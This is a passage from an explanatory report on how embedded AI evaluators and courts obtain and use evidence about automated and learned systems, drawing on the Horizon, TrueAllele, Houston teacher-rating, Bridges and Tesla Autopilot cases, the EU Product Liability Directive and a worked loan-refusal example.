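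METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio started at this level by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. If an evaluator at this level publishes no criticism, readers can't tell whether it had none or Anthropic withheld permission.

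Anthropic compared the arrangement with banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Those banks can't choose or dismiss their inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and its commitment is voluntary.

Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since their December 2025 partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would fund the work themselves. This would remove one conflict of interest but limit the work to what donors will support.

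OpenAI had disclosed less by mid-October. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the following weeks, according to the CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. It had also just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, an evaluator who depends on staff to point out problems will learn less if staff think they could be dismissed for talking.

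## How could a tribunal use such access?

A court or tribunal can order a company to hand over documents and its staff to answer questions, whereas an embedded evaluator depends on the company's goodwill. The tribunal's purpose is narrower than an auditor's, because it has to decide only what happened in one dispute, whether it was lawful, and who is responsible. In most civil cases, it only has to decide which account is more likely, so incomplete evidence about a model can be enough.

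Courts also rely largely on the parties to produce evidence. One party usually controls the system, so much of the litigation so far has been about who may see what.

### The Post Office's error log

From 2000, sub-postmasters, who ran local British post offices, had to keep their accounts in a computer system called Horizon. When the system showed a shortfall, the Post Office held them responsible, and prosecuted hundreds of them. Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu operated, was a conventional program with no learned weights. In the High Court case *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), the Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to have caused the shortfalls.

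Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, in which its staff described faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office resisted disclosing it, arguing that the log was outside its control and covered only minor problems. The Post Office's barrister suggested an inspection as a compromise, and the sub-postmasters' expert read the log at Fujitsu's premises. The experts on both sides then used it to find bugs that had affected branch accounts. The Post Office's own expert called the entries "a rich source of evidence" and accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with lasting effects on accounts.

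The log's entries also led to further evidence because they referred to separate records of how engineers had investigated each fault. The Post Office eventually disclosed more than 218,000 of these records. In February 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Mr Justice Fraser gave such remarks considerable weight because staff had written them candidly, long before any trial.

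The judge concluded that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its 2010 replacement was only slightly better. The version in use since 2017 was much more reliable, but he did not let the Post Office use it to defend the earlier ones. Similarly, if a learned model has been retrained since the disputed decision, the new version's reliability does not show that the old one was reliable.

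The change log was far less useful than the error log. The Post Office produced a spreadsheet of 19,842 software releases, about 19 changes a week, without the notes describing them, and the judge found it almost entirely unusable. A court that orders a change log should therefore specify what information each entry must contain.

An inspection can also miss records that the owner claims not to have. Fujitsu had told the Post Office that it did not keep earlier versions of the log's entries. About three months after the trial, it admitted that it had kept them, and the Post Office disclosed about 5,000. The judge did not use them and indicated that he would not have reopened the trial for them. He also found that Fujitsu could change branch accounts without the sub-postmasters' knowledge, and that it had kept inadequate records of how its staff used this power. A sub-postmaster's transaction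 record was therefore not conclusive even about their own branch.

Horizon's engineers could often trace a fault to the code and fix it, but the developers of a learned model may be unable to do this. A tribunal could still use a log of complaints and failed tests to establish what the developers knew and when. It doesn't need to know which weights caused a problem to decide whether the owner ignored it.

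### Source code for a murder defendant

In 2017, two men shot into a crowd in Jersey City and killed someone. The prosecution used the program TrueAllele to link one of the defendants, Corey Pickett, to DNA on a gun. TrueAllele compares how probable the DNA data would be if the defendant had contributed to the sample with how probable they would be if an unrelated person had. It estimates some quantities afresh for each sample, but its rules are in about 170,000 lines of code written by programmers, not in learned weights.

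In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the prosecution offered Pickett's expert a supervised reading of TrueAllele's code, with only handwritten notes allowed and automatic damages of one million dollars for mishandling the code. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading the code well enough to understand it would take more than eight years, or fewer than 60 lines a day. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey took this estimate as evidence that the offer was inadequate. The expert also needed to run the program and test it.

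The court ordered the prosecution to provide the source code and related documents, including test records, bug reports and change logs. A protective order would limit who could see the material and set penalties for breaches. Defendants have to show a particular need for such access. The judge considers the expert's reasons, how specific the request is, how the court can protect the secret, and anything unusual about the case.

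Eighteen other courts had refused requests to examine TrueAllele's code. Katyal had complained about the general tendency to deny defendants the code behind the evidence against them. The New Jersey judges thought many earlier rulings relied on one another and on studies that weren't independent. Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of his program. The judges also cited FST, a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of cases. After a court released FST's code, reviewers found that the program left some data out of its calculation without alerting the user.

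Perlin gives the opposing view in Forensic's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, asking why anyone should read code for ten years when they can test the program on data. He ran five publicly available programs on the DNA data from a gun in another case, and all five linked it to the accused. But their figures for the strength of the match ranged from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. The test therefore supports the link but not any particular figure a jury might hear.

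The New Jersey judges noted that a breathalyser's result can be compared with a blood test, but the strength of a DNA match has no true value to compare it with. Tests on samples with known contributors can still show how often a program links the wrong person, so testing is more useful than the judges' comparison suggests. They acknowledged that testing first revealed the errors in a rival program, STRmix. Its developer, STRmix (2021), says that several briefs in the case contained incorrect information about the program. FST is therefore the better example of a fault that reading the code revealed.

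Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that within two weeks of the ruling, the prosecutor asked the court to reconsider it. The ruling doesn't mention weights, but its reasoning would support a request for them if a learned model had produced the evidence.

### Secrets that the system's user couldn't check

The Houston school district rated its teachers with software from the SAS Institute, a private company. The software predicted pupils' test results from their earlier ones and attributed any difference between the predicted and actual results to the teacher. It was a learned system because its estimates came from data, though it was much simpler than a neural network. According to Courthouse News, the district had announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated as ineffective. Education Week (2017) reports that SAS treated the method as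 a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could verify a score.

The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed its claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. A public employer has to give teachers enough information to show that their dismissal rests on a mistake, and the court thought these teachers might not have received it. Scores were also hard to correct because the software calculated them together. The district had told teachers that changing one teacher's data would require reanalyzing the whole district and could alter everyone else's score.

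If SAS's secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the court's remedy would be to overturn the district's policy without making SAS reveal its method. The parties settled that October. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

The Welsh case about face recognition also concerned a user that couldn't check a supplier's product. South Wales Police scanned the faces of passers-by, including a Cardiff resident called Ed Bridges, and compared them with a list of wanted people. The software was a learned model, and its manufacturer refused on commercial grounds to reveal details of its training data. British public authorities have a legal duty to consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes. In *R (Bridges) v Chief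 Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached this duty by never properly checking the software for bias.

The court did not find that the software was biased, and the police records could not have settled the question. In the figures before the court, 84 of 102 alerts for women were false (82%), compared with 124 of 188 for men (66%). The police protected people's privacy by immediately deleting the faces of anyone who triggered no alert, but this meant nobody knew how many women and men the cameras had scanned, which was needed to measure bias. If the cameras had scanned equal numbers of each, men would have had more false alerts per person.

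Goulding (2021) concludes from *Bridges v South Wales Police* that public authorities can't meet this duty by saying they lack information. In both cases, the courts could act against the user of a secret system without seeing how it worked. Secrecy can therefore be costly for suppliers, because public customers may have to stop using their products. This approach is less useful against a private lender, which doesn't owe its customers the same constitutional or public duties.

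### The data from a Tesla crash

In April 2019, a Tesla drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on, and the driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. Autopilot used learned networks to recognise objects and written rules for decisions such as when to warn the driver.

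Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a package of crash data and deleted its own copy. Tesla later said it could not find the data. The *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that the claimants had hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's computer and showed that Tesla's servers had received it. Tesla told the jury it had been clumsy but had not deliberately hidden anything.

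In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the claimants' expert used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot had kept steering, without warning the driver to take over, on a road its map marked as restricted for automatic steering. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set the claimants' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

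Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell how much the dispute over the data affected the award. But the claimants won without explaining how the network recognised objects. As in the investigation of the Uber crash in Tempe, they could use records of what the system had done and evidence of how its designers expected it to behave. Their evidence might have been much weaker if the car's computer had been destroyed, since only Tesla would have had a copy of the data.

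### How parties can examine a secret

A court can appoint its own expert, who examines the model and reports to both sides. This helps a refused applicant who can't afford to hire an expert. But with only one expert, the parties may not notice a mistake, so they need to be able to question the report. In the Post Office case, each side had its own expert, and the Post Office found it hard to deny the bugs that both experts accepted.

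Another option is a closed inspection, in which an expert works on a secured computer under agreed restrictions. To audit a learned model, the expert must have everything needed to run it on that computer and be able to use their own tests. Otherwise the inspection will be as unhelpful as taking handwritten notes on TrueAllele.

Courts can also set up a confidentiality ring, a named group of the only people allowed to see the secret. It is often limited to outside lawyers and experts. Pickett's lawyers proposed excluding anyone with a commercial interest in competing software. In cases about stolen trade secrets, EU law requires the group to include at least one person from each party as well as the lawyers.

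The main objection is that people can't answer evidence they aren't allowed to see. An applicant may be the only one who knows that a recorded debt was paid off years ago, and their lawyer can't ask them about it without revealing the record. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that judges couldn't introduce a secret procedure of this kind into an ordinary civil trial for damages unless Parliament authorised it. The court distinguished this procedure from the limits on access that courts accept in some commercial cases.

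The objection is much stronger for an applicant's own data and the reasons for the decision than for a file of weights. Few applicants could say anything useful about the weights, so their expert can examine them on their behalf. But applicants need to see their data and the reasons themselves, and the lender has little basis for claiming that information such as their income is its trade secret. If the owner of a system refuses even a confidential inspection, a court can also refuse to rely on the system's output.

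### When the owner of the evidence won't produce it

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes this choice explicit for defective products, which now include software and AI systems. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

Suppose a learned model controls how a home battery charges, and the battery catches fire. Under Article 9, the homeowner must first present enough facts and evidence, such as a fire investigator's report, to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It must consider trade secrets and can take measures to protect them. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from the homeowner.

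The court can also require the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form if the cost and effort are proportionate. A judge could ask for a chart of the battery's temperature and charging current before the fire, and for test results with an explanation of what each test measured. A file of weights alone would not be enough, but the manufacturer doesn't have to translate its network into readable rules, which may be impossible.

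The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Article 10 makes this easier through presumptions, which the manufacturer can rebut:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
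| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for learned models, because it applies even if the manufacturer has disclosed everything. According to the directive's introductory recitals, claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works or why its characteristics make their case hard to prove. If nobody can say why the model overcharged the battery, the manufacturer bears more of the risk.

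How much the presumption helps a claimant depends on what "likely" means. Courts in English-speaking countries usually decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so a claimant who has shown that a defect is likely may already have won without the presumption. German courts generally require the judge to be convinced, so the presumption could make a larger difference there.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it won't help someone who was refused a loan. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI in claims based on fault, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

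### Should courts presume that a computer was right?

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a party who relied on computer evidence in a criminal trial had to prove that the machine worked. Parliament abolished this requirement, partly because it was burdensome for ordinary records. The presumption saves time when nobody doubts the computer, but it meant that sub-postmasters needed evidence of faults that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could obtain.

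Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the rule for criminal cases, but the consultation did not change the law. A reform would also have to deal with a difficulty that Horizon didn't present, which is that a learned model can run exactly as its developers intended and still be wrong. If face-recognition software matches a stranger to a wanted person, the computer may have been working properly, so proving that it was does little to show that the match is correct.

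American federal courts admit expert testimony only if it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the same conditions to a machine's output when a party presents it without an expert, except for output from simple scientific instruments. A party relying on a learned model would probably need tests on cases like the disputed one, since good average performance wouldn't show that the model is reliable for poor photographs or rare kinds of applicant.

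The responsible committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Some critics worry that the rule would encourage parties to present machine evidence without an expert whom the other side can question. The proposal still needs approval from the federal judiciary's governing body and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

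### A refused loan before a tribunal

Suppose the lender's three-unit network refused an applicant on 20 May. The refusal letter gave "a missed payment" as the reason. The applicant complains to a tribunal and produces a bank statement showing debts of 8,000 euros. On 1 June, the lender replaced version 1 of the network with version 3, whose weights differ by at most 0.01. The tribunal orders the lender to provide six kinds of material.

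| Material | Question it answers | Answer in this case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | How does the program use the score? | It approves scores of zero or above | What score this applicant gets |
| Weights of version 1 | Would correct data have changed the result? | Yes, a debt of 8 gives a score of 1.0 | Whether the lender used version 1 |
| Change log | Which version was in use on 20 May? | Version 1 | What happened to this applicant |
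| Action log | What did the model receive, and who decided? | Income 32, debt 12, one missed payment; score −0.2; nobody reviewed it | Whether the debt was correct |
| Training data | What could the model learn from? | Very few borrowers with missed payments | Whether this caused its odd treatment of them |
| Explanation | What reason did the lender give? | The missed payment | Whether that reason is true |

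The bank statement and the action log show the mistake, and the weights show that it changed the decision, since the applicant would have got the loan with the correct debt. The weights also show that the lender's explanation was wrong. If the expert removes the missed payment but leaves the debt at 12, the score is −1.4, so the lender would still have refused. The tribunal can establish all of this without the code or the training data.

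The tribunal needs the right version of the model. If the lender ran version 3 on the recorded figures, the score would be 0.68, and the tribunal might conclude that the model had approved the loan and an employee had refused it. So the tribunal should ask for a fingerprint of the weights recorded before the dispute, and for evidence that the live service used those weights.

If the applicant also claims that the lender discriminates against women, the tribunal could compare the action logs of many applicants by sex to see whether women are refused more often. The network has no input for sex, but its use of income or missed payments could still put women at a disadvantage. In a 1989 case about pay at the Danish company Danfoss, the EU's Court of Justice held that once a worker had shown that women earned less on average, an employer with a completely opaque pay system had to prove that it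 did not discriminate. EU law on access to services similarly shifts the burden of proof once the facts suggest discrimination. The lender might then have to open its model and training data to defend itself, even if the applicant could not have forced it to.

The lender is responsible to the applicant for the wrong debt figure, though it may recover its costs from the credit agency if the agency supplied the figure. A private lender is usually free to decide whom it lends to, so the tribunal is unlikely to order it to grant the loan. The tribunal is more likely to order a correction and a new decision, and it can award compensation if the applicant proves that the refusal caused a loss.
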